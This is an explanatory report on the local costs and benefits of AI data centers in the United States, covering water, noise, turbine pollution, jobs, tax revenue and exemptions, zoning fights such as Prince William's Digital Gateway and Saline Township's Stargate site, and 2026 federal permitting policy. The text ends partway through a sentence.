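Most existing data centers use much less water than these examples. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, found that most use no more than a large office building and that their water use is currently sustainable. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a brief from a George Mason University research center, puts the share at 83%. A large office building uses about 6.7 million gallons a year, or 18,000 a day, according to Henrico Citizen. Even the lowest figure in the table is nearly three times that amount, so the office building comparison may not hold for the largest new projects.

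Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for 0.6 to 1.1% of the water drawn from public systems nationwide in 2030 if their efficiency doesn't improve. That share is small, but a single data center can use up a small town's spare water capacity.

### Noise

Cooling fans and transformers cause most of the steady hum that neighbors complain about. The main tone of a fan, in hertz, is

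(number of blades × revolutions per minute) / 60

A six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute hums at 118 hertz, close to the 120-hertz hum of an American transformer. Low tones travel far and pass through walls easily.

Noise limits usually use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which give less weight to low tones because human hearing is less sensitive to them. This weighting subtracts about 16 decibels from a tone near 120 hertz. A data center can therefore meet the limit and still produce a hum that bothers people indoors. At one data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, residents reported a hum and vibration even though a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at a home's property line, below the limit of 55.

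A review by Bray and Dominici (2026), *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, found reported levels from 39 to above 70 dB(A). This range is a poor guide to what neighbors hear, because people took the readings at different distances and often with uncalibrated meters. The review found no peer-reviewed field measurements at any named American site and no studies of health effects specific to data centers. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also describes the research on noise as limited. Existing research therefore does not show whether the hum damages health or is harmless.

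Companies can reduce the noise. Near the Great Oak neighborhood in Prince William County, Virginia, new fans at Amazon's data centers lowered readings from about 58–65 dB(A) to 48–55. A drop of 10 decibels generally sounds half as loud to people. Residents estimated the cost at $30 million, and some low-frequency tones remained.

Bray and Dominici think cooling design probably matters most, although nobody has compared operating sites directly. Both air-cooled chillers and evaporative towers use large fans, so saving water doesn't necessarily make a building quieter. JLARC found that a large majority of Virginia's data centers cause no noise complaints because of their location or design.

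### Air pollution from turbines and diesel generators

Some developers install gas turbines on site because a grid connection can take years. The best-measured case is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center near the Tennessee-Mississippi border. Its turbines, in Southaven, Mississippi, had a capacity of about 1,500 megawatts by May 2026.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide around the turbines with readings from the same days in the previous two years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide was about 50% higher, the most abnormal increase among 656 urban locations. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants could not explain the increase, because their combined emissions would have had to be about 75 times higher to cause it.

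About 116,000 people live in the affected area, and 76% of them are Black. Roughly two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines. Using a model, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the pollution causes 4.4 premature deaths a year, at a cost of $49 million. A more recent estimate of how fine particles affect mortality nearly doubles the number of deaths. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or harm from ozone.

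Selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, could prevent most of the damage. Turbines without it produced 78% of the electricity but 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Over 30 years, the equipment would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. Mississippi did not require it because the state treated the turbines as temporary.

Diesel backup generators are a smaller concern at most sites because they normally run only for tests and power failures, though they emit roughly ten times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as the uncontrolled turbines. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that testing ten 2.5-megawatt generators emits about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Southaven turbines emit about 1,900. JLARC attributed less than 4% of regional nitrogen oxide emissions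 to backup generators even in Northern Virginia, where data centers are densely clustered. The state was still studying whether the generators cause harm nearby.

### Farmland and nearby homes

The largest projects take up a lot of land. Halper and colleagues report that Prince William County abandoned a plan for as many as 37 buildings on 1,700 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. In Loudoun County, Amazon has built data centers on former farmland as close as 50 feet to houses.

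Data centers pose little threat to the country's farmland as a whole. Companies are planning or building more than 3,000 of them. If each took 500 acres of farmland, which is surely far more than most will, the total would be 1.5 million acres, under 0.2% of the country's roughly 880 million acres. But that doesn't help someone whose view changes from a field to a windowless building. JLARC found that a third of Virginia's data centers are near residential areas and blamed inadequate local planning and zoning, so local governments can partly prevent this problem.

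### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction employs about 1,500 people at its peak but usually takes only 12 to 18 months. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia. About 59,000 of them are in construction, according to GMU CARE, and they last only as long as companies keep building.

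Counts like these don't show how many jobs a county would have had anyway. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* addresses this by comparing places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose 2 to 5%, which helps owners and hurts renters. (An average for a whole county can't show what happened to the houses next door.)

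Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found lasting gains in employment, a construction boost strongest in the early years, and higher house prices. They used a different method, predicting where data centers would grow from each county's distance to long-haul fiber cables and its college-educated urban population in 1980.

Data centers create local jobs, but few for their size. A county that needs several hundred permanent jobs would usually do better with a factory of similar cost.

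### Property tax revenue

Loudoun County is the strongest case for supporters. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) shows that data centers supply 45% of all local taxes and 69% of the year's increase. Buddy Rizer, the county's director of economic development, told the Washington Examiner that the larger commercial tax base saves the average homeowner about $3,800 a year. Independent Women (2026), an advocacy group, reports that data centers pay more than $26 in taxes for every dollar of county services they receive, which is plausible because they place little demand on schools.

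The $3,800 probably includes some savings that data centers did not cause. Rizer linked it to a tax rate cut of 48 cents per $100 of property value, which would save $3,800 on a house worth about $790,000. But when house values rise, a county can collect the same revenue at a lower rate. The value of Loudoun's taxable residential property grew by about half over the five years to 2026, partly because of new houses, so the rate might have fallen somewhat without data centers.

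Most of the tax revenue comes from the computers rather than the building. Loudoun values data centers at $609 per square foot, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*. (Independent Women mistakenly gives this as the tax paid per square foot.) At the 2026 rate of 80.5 cents per $100, the tax on the building is about $4.90 per square foot, or $1.2 million a year for a 250,000-square-foot building. Equipment is taxed at $4.15 per $100, so every $1 billion of equipment on the tax roll yields $41.5 million a year.

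A county's revenue therefore depends heavily on its tax rate for equipment. Some Virginia localities have cut that rate to attract data centers, while Prince William County (2025) reports raising its rate from $2.15 to $3.70. JLARC found that the data center industry supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established markets.

Reliance on one industry also makes a budget harder to plan. Data Center Dynamics reports that Loudoun once overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, and that it has considered setting aside more than $70 million to cover such shortfalls.

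### How a state tax break can benefit a county

Most states let data centers buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a data center in Texas qualifies if it is larger than 100,000 square feet and its owner agrees to create 20 well-paid jobs and invest $200 million over five years. The exemption covers the state's 6.25% tax on equipment, software and electricity for up to 15 years, or 20 for larger projects. Companies regularly replace their servers, and they save on tax again with each new purchase.

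Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax and a county with Loudoun's equipment tax. The sales tax exemption saves the company $60 million. If the county values the servers at 50% of their price in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10%, it collects about $62 million over five years, roughly as much as the state gives up.

County officials therefore have good reason to defend a tax break that costs the state money. Rizer defended Virginia's exemption in 2026 while the state Senate was trying to recover $1.9 billion by repealing it, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The benefit to counties is less clear where local governments share the sales tax. AutoInformed, quoting the watchdog group Good Jobs First, puts the losses of Georgia's local governments at $1.1 billion in 2026. Counties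 without a data center lose most clearly, since they share in the state's lost revenue and collect no property tax in return.

### The public cost of one project

Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is exempt from state and local sales tax on its equipment for 20 years. The figures in the table come from Angelo (2026), *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, or are calculated from figures in it. The news site Sherwood News estimated the tax break by applying the combined 9.56% tax rate to about $35 billion of chips.

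| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced investment | $10 billion |
| Estimated tax break | $3.3 billion |
| Meta's commitment to local infrastructure | over $300 million |
| Construction workers at the peak | over 5,000 |
| Permanent jobs | over 500 |
| Tax break per permanent job | about $6.6 million |
| Yearly revenue needed to match the tax break over 20 years | $165 million |

Angelo gives no figure for the taxes Hyperion will pay each year, so the last row is a break-even point, not a forecast. Subtracting the infrastructure money lowers the cost per job to about $6 million. Counting construction work lowers it more. If 5,000 people worked for three full years, a generous assumption, the project would provide 15,000 years of construction work, plus 10,000 years of permanent work over 20 years. The tax break would still cost a lot, about $132,000 per year of work.

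All these figures assume that Meta would have built in Louisiana without the exemption. If it would otherwise have built elsewhere, the state gave up no tax revenue, because it would have had no chips to tax. Nobody can know this for a single project, but Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* cites an audit that found about 70% of Georgia's data center construction would have happened anyway.

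If 70% of ten projects like Hyperion would have come without the exemption, as in Georgia, the state would give up $23 billion on those seven and attract the other three, with 1,500 permanent jobs. Each additional job would cost about $15 million, before counting any other taxes from those three projects. To be worth its cost, the exemption would have to be decisive much more often than in Georgia or bring in a great deal of other revenue.

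According to Brookings, incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with data centers that large technology companies built for themselves, and power, land and fiber determine where those companies build. But companies told JLARC that the exemption is an important factor in their decisions. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak (2026) adds that Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states before it introduced its own exemption.

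### The $3.3 billion estimate for Texas

Another $3.3 billion figure often appears in the debate over Texas, sometimes attributed to Good Jobs First or given without a time period. Every Texan's *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers* (2026) traces it to the state comptroller, who projected that loss for the two-year budget covering 2028 and 2029, or about $1.65 billion a year. Good Jobs First's own report cites losses of $1.3 billion for 2026 and up to $9 billion in total between 2025 and 2030.

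The projection is probably too low. The comptroller's office told state senators in July that it had approved many more data centers since its last estimate, which The Texas Tribune gives as $3.2 billion. Auditors had checked only 20 of the 138 qualified data centers and found that six had violated their terms, including at least four that had not created the required jobs.

The industry usually answers that the wider economic benefits exceed the lost tax. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, cites a study it commissioned from PwC, which credited data centers with $65.8 billion of Texas's economic output in 2024 and 103,000 direct jobs. If each of the 335 data centers now operating in Texas employed 50 people, the total would be about 17,000, so most of the 103,000 jobs are probably in construction or related businesses. To show that the exemption pays for itself, the industry would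 also need to show how much of the economic output depends on the exemption and how much tax the state collects from that portion. GMU CARE reports that Virginia recovers about 48 cents in other revenue for every dollar it exempts.

Walczak makes the better argument that a sales tax is supposed to fall on what consumers buy, and a server is production equipment, like a machine in a factory. Taxing servers raises the price of what businesses produce with them, and shoppers then pay sales tax on that higher price. In 46 states, manufacturers pay no sales tax on machinery, and unlike data centers they rarely have to promise jobs or investment in return. On this view, a well-designed sales tax would never have collected the $3.3 billion.

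This is a good reason not to single out data centers for a tax that factories avoid. It doesn't show that Texas can afford the exemption, or that data centers pay enough for the roads, water and other public services they need. A state could leave servers untaxed and still charge the companies for those services some other way.

### How Virginians' views compare with the evidence

In the March 2026 Post-Schar School poll of Virginia voters, Halper and colleagues report, 59% said data centers harm the local environment and 57% said they worsen home energy bills. Only 14% saw a positive effect on either. But 56% said data centers are good for jobs, and more voters saw a benefit to the local economy than saw harm.

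The public may overestimate the jobs data centers bring, since few are permanent, and probably underestimates how much they help local finances. In Loudoun, 51% of voters said data centers improve funding for local government, but the same share said they worsen tax bills, even though the county has lowered its property tax rate. Only 160 Loudoun voters took part, so the margin of error is about 8 points. Voters may be noticing their bills rather than the rate. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the average homeowner's bill was due to rise by about $141 in 2026, with the rate unchanged, because home values had risen.

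Some common complaints are well founded, while others are exaggerated or apply only to certain sites.

| Complaint | How well the evidence supports it | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Few permanent jobs | Well supported | Size and type of data center |
| Costly state tax breaks | Well supported where most projects would have come anyway | Length of the exemption, and whether it covers electricity |
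| Pollution from on-site turbines | Well supported at Southaven | Catalytic controls, and how many people live downwind |
| Pollution from diesel backup | Often overstated for a whole region | Number of generators and hours of use |
| Water shortages | Overstated nationally, but serious in some towns | Cooling method and spare capacity on the hottest day |
| Loss of farmland | Overstated nationally | Local zoning |
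| Noise | Depends on the site | Fan design and distance to homes |
| No benefit to local taxpayers | Wrong in Loudoun, possible elsewhere | Equipment tax rate and local tax breaks |

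## How a local fight over a data center proceeds

A company usually needs a local government's permission to build a large data center, so residents have the most influence before construction starts. Many of the sites are farmland, where local rules don't allow industrial buildings, so the company has to ask the local government for a rezoning, which changes what may be built on the land.

### Before the public knows

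A developer often begins with an option, a contract that lets it buy land at an agreed price if it gets permission to build. At this stage only the developer and the landowners make the decisions, and they don't have to tell anyone else about the deal.

Many developers work under a code name or through a shell company. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google concealed its involvement for nearly six months by using a company called Deep Meadow Ventures, according to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study by the consultancy Carbon Direct of 46 canceled or stalled projects. Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

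Developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal the company's identity or plans. Companies want this secrecy because landowners would charge more if they knew the buyer was Google, for example, and competitors could learn where it was expanding. But officials may spend months discussing a project that their voters can't ask about. Secrecy was a leading complaint in four of the seven fights that Gutierrez studied in depth.

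Residents' main tool at this point is a public-records request. A request in Franklin Township led a local reporter to identify Google in July 2025. Residents can also suspect secrecy where there is none. In Monroe County, Georgia, opponents were angry about an NDA that concerned a different Google project and that the county had publicly refused to sign.

### The application and the vote

The plan becomes public once the developer applies for rezoning. Professional planners review it, a planning commission makes a recommendation, and an elected board decides. The board can ignore the recommendation. In Warrenton, Virginia, the town council approved an Amazon data center 4–3 in February 2023, even though the planning commission had recommended against it.

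If local rules already allow data centers on a site, the developer can build "by right". Officials then check only whether the plans follow the rules, and residents have much less chance of stopping the project.

Residents can't vote on a rezoning, but they can fill the hearings, bring in experts and threaten to vote board members out. Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Opponents don't need a formal group, though. In Monroe County, they relied on a Facebook group, yard signs and a newspaper column. Several hundred people came to a meeting in August 2025, and the county board refused the rezoning 5–0.

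A developer that expects to lose can withdraw before the vote. Google did this in Franklin Township, minutes before the council was due to decide. Withdrawing let it reapply after three months, while a denial would have made it wait a year. But in April 2025, the board in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 against letting the developer Balico withdraw, then 6–1 against its data center and gas plant.

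### After the vote

Even a clear approval may not last. The aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, approved a rezoning 6–0 in April 2024, then unanimously removed data centers from the town's zoning code six months later. In Warrenton, all four council members who had voted for Amazon's data center lost their seats in November 2024. The new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal. Voters can also remove officials before their terms end through a recall election, as they did in a 2023 data center dispute in Cascade Locks, Oregon, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

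Either side can go to court. Residents usually challenge how a board reached its decision, while a developer may argue that the board had no right to refuse.

A council can also pass a moratorium, which gives it time to write rules. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reported that local governments, and some states, increasingly act before anyone has proposed a data center. Cleveland's city council, for example, paused new standalone data centers. A developer may not be able to wait for a moratorium to end, even though it doesn't reject any particular project.

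Local governments now seem more willing to refuse data centers. Among the projects that Gutierrez tracked from January 2024 to May 2026, developers withdrew 20, while local governments denied seven and banned three through zoning. Carbon Direct, now named Relae, counted five withdrawals, seven denials and four bans from July to September 2026, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). The share of these projects that governments stopped therefore rose from 10 of 30 to 11 of 16. These numbers are small, and they leave out projects that were only stalled or revised.

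The communities that stopped or stalled data centers were mostly average in income and racial makeup. Only two of the 46 projects were in areas that ranked in the top fifth nationally for low-income residents, and only four were in the top fifth for people of color. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most exposed to pollution are the least likely to win. That may be true, but the study covers only projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so it can't show how many data centers companies proposed in poorer areas or how often residents there fought one and lost.

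### The Digital Gateway in Prince William County

The Digital Gateway would have been the largest data center campus in the world. The developers QTS and Compass Datacenters planned up to 37 buildings beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. The buildings would have had over 22 million square feet of floor space on about 2,000 acres, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

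Many people on the site itself stood to gain. Potomac Local's *Compass Drops Appeal on Digital Gateway* reports that more than 90 property owners, including entire neighborhoods, had been under contract to sell since 2022.

The county's Board of Supervisors approved three rezonings 4–3 in December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, complained that a lame-duck board had rushed the vote. The trust sued, and so did 12 residents known collectively as the Oak Valley Homeowners Association.

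The opponents won because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. Judge Kimberly Irving declared the rezonings void in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on March 31, 2026. The appeals court found that the notices had violated both state law and the county's zoning ordinance, according to Potomac Local's *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*. The law firm Williams Mullen, in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), warned that similar mistakes could lead to other large approvals being overturned.

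By then the county had spent more than $1.6 million on legal fees. The American Battlefield Trust reported in *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents* that the supervisors voted unanimously in April not to appeal. Compass gave up later that month. QTS took the case to the Virginia Supreme Court but then withdrew, which ended the project.

The courts never ruled that data centers were a bad use of the land. The county could have advertised a new hearing and voted again, but the supervisors had declined to defend the original approval, so they were unlikely to grant another.

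QTS said the campus would have brought tens of billions of dollars in investment, substantial local tax revenue and thousands of long-term jobs. The jobs claim is plausible, because a campus of that size would employ about 4,400 people at the staffing level the industry calls typical in Virginia.

### Stargate in Saline Township

Related Digital is building a data center in Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, even though the township refused it. The data center is for Oracle and OpenAI and is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. It will use more than a gigawatt of power, equal to about 25% of the current peak capacity of DTE, the local utility, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

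On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning about 575 acres of farmland, AI Directory reports. Related Digital and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. In Michigan, a local government can't completely ban a lawful, economically viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for that use, as Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) explains.

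The Saline Township board settled within weeks, so no court decided whether a farming township needs a data center. The board met with its lawyers and the planning commission in closed session for more than two hours, then approved an agreement. Only the township supervisor, Jim Marion, voted against it, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

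The parties filed the agreement on October 15 as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce like a ruling. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the agreement provided $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for area fire services. Related Digital also agreed to protect water resources and create a decommissioning fund. Michigan Public later described a pledge to invest $10 million in the township.

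The farmland and community money comes to about $2,600 per resident, far less than respondents to the University of Virginia's survey typically wanted in exchange for their support. But the township was in a weaker position than those respondents because it was negotiating over a lawsuit it might lose.

The settlement left residents with little say. A resident named Haushalter asked to join the court case, but a judge refused in early 2026, according to WXYZ. State regulators had approved DTE's power contracts on December 18, 2025. DTE says the data center won't raise other customers' rates. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objects that the public versions of the contracts are heavily redacted and don't prove this.

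The data center is now under construction, with major work in progress by April 2026 and a groundbreaking ceremony held by the developers in June. Its cost rose from about $7 billion to more than $43 billion by July (Braddock, 2026, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*). In October, John James, the Republican candidate for governor, campaigned outside the site (Jackson, 2026, *Governor's race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project*).

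The township kept some control over taxes. The settlement required it to approve a tax break, and Oracle asked for 50% off its property taxes for 12 years, based on a value of $43 billion. The board instead used the settlement's value of $4.8 billion. If the other terms stayed the same, the tax break is about a ninth of what Oracle wanted. The board also added a clawback, which lets governments demand the money back if the project doesn't meet certain conditions.

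### Loudoun County and Van Buren Township

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the best-known place to have welcomed data centers. Data center revenue has helped it cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade, according to Halper and colleagues. David Spahr, a retiree who has lived in the county for three decades, told them the data centers' effect was "generally positive". As late as 2023, most Virginia voters were comfortable with a new data center in their own community.

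That view is now unusual. In March 2026, only 25% of Loudoun voters said data centers had a positive effect on property tax rates. Terry Clower, a professor of public policy at George Mason University, blamed technology companies for explaining the benefits badly. The amount of construction probably matters too, since residents who accepted the early data centers did not necessarily agree to live among hundreds of them.

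Officials elsewhere still approve very large projects. In October 2026, the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, approved the site plan for a 1-gigawatt Google data center. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) describes the approval as the last major permit the project needed. The data center should begin operating by late 2027.

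Neither Van Buren nor Loudoun proves that most residents will accept a data center today. The commission's approval doesn't show what Van Buren's residents think, and Loudoun's voters have become much more critical of data centers. A recent project that most residents supported in a poll or referendum would be better evidence for the industry.

### How companies respond to opposition

Companies often offer a community benefit agreement, a contract that promises money or protections in return for local support. Gutierrez says that standard packages consistently fail when developers negotiate them under pressure, because residents see them as concessions. But Gutierrez studied stopped and stalled projects, which leaves out the cases where a late offer worked. In Saline, the payments came very late and construction went ahead, though probably mainly because of the lawsuit.

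Some companies change the design. After the city council in San Marcos, Texas, failed to approve one data center in August 2025, the developer proposed stricter limits on water use. The council heard more than 130 public comments and refused again, 5–2, in February 2026.

A developer may also respond with advertising. Related Digital hung banners around the Saline site with slogans such as "Paying our own way on energy" and "Low water-use by design", according to Michigan Public (2026). The slogans address common complaints, but the project already had its approval when the banners went up.

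Developers can also respond to opposition by proposing a project somewhere else. In 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, after planners in two neighboring cities wrote letters opposing it. Tract later proposed another project elsewhere in the Phoenix area. A cancellation can therefore protect one community without reducing the number of data centers in the country.

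Being open from the start doesn't guarantee a better reception. In Delhi Township, Michigan, the backers of a possible data center said they wanted residents "to know everything and to know everything first", according to CBS News' *Delhi Township officials say they knew nothing about Holt-area data center plan*. The township had refused to sign any NDAs. House (2026) reported in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* that within days of the announcement, local officials told the developers to "cease all efforts".

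### Whether shifting rules make investment impossible

Companies complain that they can't plan a project that takes years if the rules keep changing. One developer blamed changed zoning rules when it abandoned a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina, according to Fortune (2026). In Peculiar and Prince William County, developers won the vote but still lost the project, in Prince William because the county made a mistake.

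The cost of a failed project depends on when it fails. Suppose a company spends $50 million preparing each site for a $10 billion data center, and half of its projects fail before construction. It then spends $100 million on preparation for each data center it builds, or 1% of its cost. That is expensive but unlikely to rule out investment. The loss could be many times larger if a court or a new council stops a project after the company has ordered chips and borrowed billions.

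Companies therefore have a strong case for protecting valid approvals from later rule changes, and residents have an equally strong case against secrecy before approval, since they can't object to a plan they don't know about. A law could require developers to disclose the eventual user and the data center's power and water needs before the first hearing, and in return protect approved projects from new zoning rules. Early disclosure would also bring out disputes while changing or moving a project is still cheap. But it wouldn't help a company in a place like Delhi Township, where officials didn't want a data center at all.

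### How much construction opposition has stopped

The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia says public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data center projects. The institute doesn't define "stalled" or "blocked" or say what period the figure covers, and more recent counts are higher.

Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts projects canceled after sustained local opposition, based on information from public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Relae also counts cancellations, though its earlier study included only projects that were at least 100 megawatts or explicitly for AI, and excluded those that failed for unrelated reasons such as financing. Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects, and the public summary in *Q1 2026* (2026) defines neither term. The consultancy STL Partners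 also includes delays, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026).

| Counter | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
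| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| STL Partners | Not given | Delayed or canceled | Not given | About $77 billion |

Heatmap's total for July to September is twice Relae's for the same months, so the total clearly depends on which projects are counted and how they are valued. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae values the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 billion. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) misprints this figure as "million".

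Dollar values are also a poor measure of lost construction. If Related Digital had abandoned its Saline project in September 2025, it would have added about $7 billion to the totals, compared with $43 billion ten months later. And a company that cancels one project may spend the money on another.

Comparing the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that Heatmap News expects the largest technology companies to invest in data centers and AI in 2026 makes the losses look too large, because a canceled project's value covers several years of spending.

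Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), updated on November 6, lists 555 campuses in operation, 274 under construction and 703 planned. Counted as individual buildings, 1,419 are operating, 571 are under construction and 2,602 are planned. Relae's 16 cancellations in a single quarter equal about 2% of the planned campuses, and about 17 campuses are under construction for each cancellation.

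These figures don't show how fast the industry is growing. In June, Cleanview (2026) listed only 751 operating data centers and 1,106 planned projects, but it may have used a different unit. Construction Dive, using Cleanview's data, reported that operating projects rose by 124% between March and August. Few data centers are built that quickly, so most of the increase must come from better or different counting. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* gives more direct evidence that construction is still growing despite the cancellations.

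Local opposition is one of several reasons projects are delayed. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the causes.

Opponents have stopped only a small share of national data center construction so far, but about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, according to Heatmap News. About $1 trillion of investment still faces sustained opposition.

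## What federal and state politicians have done

President Donald Trump wants companies to build data centers quickly, and on December 3, 2026, he signed a law that speeds up federal permits for the power plants and lines they need. But neither Trump nor Congress has taken away the power of states and local governments to refuse a data center. New York and Oregon now have statewide pauses, both ordered by their governors.

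### The administration's case for building

The administration argues that the United States is competing with China and builds too slowly. At the signing ceremony, Trump blamed "red tape, regulation and endless litigation". He said China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in the past four years while the United States had built one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026). Officials said the law could bring in $1.5 trillion of energy investment, but that includes energy projects of every kind, so only part would serve data centers.

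In August, Trump was also urging communities to accept data centers for the jobs and tax revenue, St. George (2026) reported in *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*. He wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse them only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar. Loudoun County's budget is evidence for the tax revenue, but the case for jobs is weaker because a data center employs few people once it opens.

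Trump first ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers in July 2025. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and the equipment that supplies them. It told agencies to look for exemptions from lengthy environmental reviews and to offer suitable federal land. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted off-grid gas plants that serve data centers from some acid-rain rules, according to the Bloomberg article *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026).

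Trump has left it to the companies to win over residents. "You have to convince your communities how great these things are," he told them on July 23, 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints* (2026). He used the speech to promote the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise about household bills that technology companies had made in March. Rowe (2026), in *Trump speaks about Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, expected him to announce that 23 governors had also signed.

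### Whether the national interest requires faster building

A country with more computing power can develop stronger AI models sooner and use them more widely in research, defense and business. The whole country shares these benefits, but the county that hosts a data center bears the noise and loses open land. A county can therefore have a good reason to refuse a data center that would benefit the country overall, and if every county refuses, the country loses the benefit. Governments have long overruled local objections to highways and power lines for the same reason.

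A national delay could be expensive. If computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, a halt of *T* years leaves a country with

1/*g*<sup>*T*</sup>

of the capacity it would otherwise have had. If capacity doubles every year, a one-year halt leaves half. A rival that started level and kept building would then have twice as much. Companies would also lose money on chips they had already bought. Over a five-year life, $1 billion of chips loses about $200 million in value for each year it sits unused.

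A pause in one state reduces the country's new data center capacity much less than a national pause would, because companies can build elsewhere. If a state would have hosted a share *s* of the year's new capacity, and companies move a fraction *m* of that to other states, the country loses *s* × (1 − *m*) of the year's new capacity. For example, if the state's share is 10% and companies move 70% of it, the country loses 3%. A single county's refusal has an even smaller effect. But the effect of each pause grows as more states join, because companies have fewer other places to build.

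Data centers also need more than local permission. Power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centers, according to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. Trump's comparison with China's nuclear program is therefore a better argument for building power plants than for overruling a zoning board. Faster construction also harms the environment. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group BloombergNEF that completing every gas plant now planned for a data center site would raise emissions from American power generation by about 10% from their 2025 level.

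People who think AI itself is harmful don't see more computing power as a benefit, so they would welcome a slower build-out. The administration can answer that China would keep building, and that a town that blocks a data center cannot negotiate a slowdown with China.

The national-interest argument is strong against a nationwide moratorium but weak against one county's refusal. It also gives the government a reason to compensate residents. If the country gains as much as the administration believes, it can afford to pay the communities that put up with the data centers.

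### The December 2026 permitting law

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act 62–33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) promises faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

Most of the law concerns energy and infrastructure in general. It changes the federal reviews that protect endangered species and water quality, as well as the broader environmental reviews that the National Environmental Policy Act requires. It also gives opponents less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, lets fewer of them sue, and reduces courts' power to block construction.

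EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) sets out the clauses on electricity costs:

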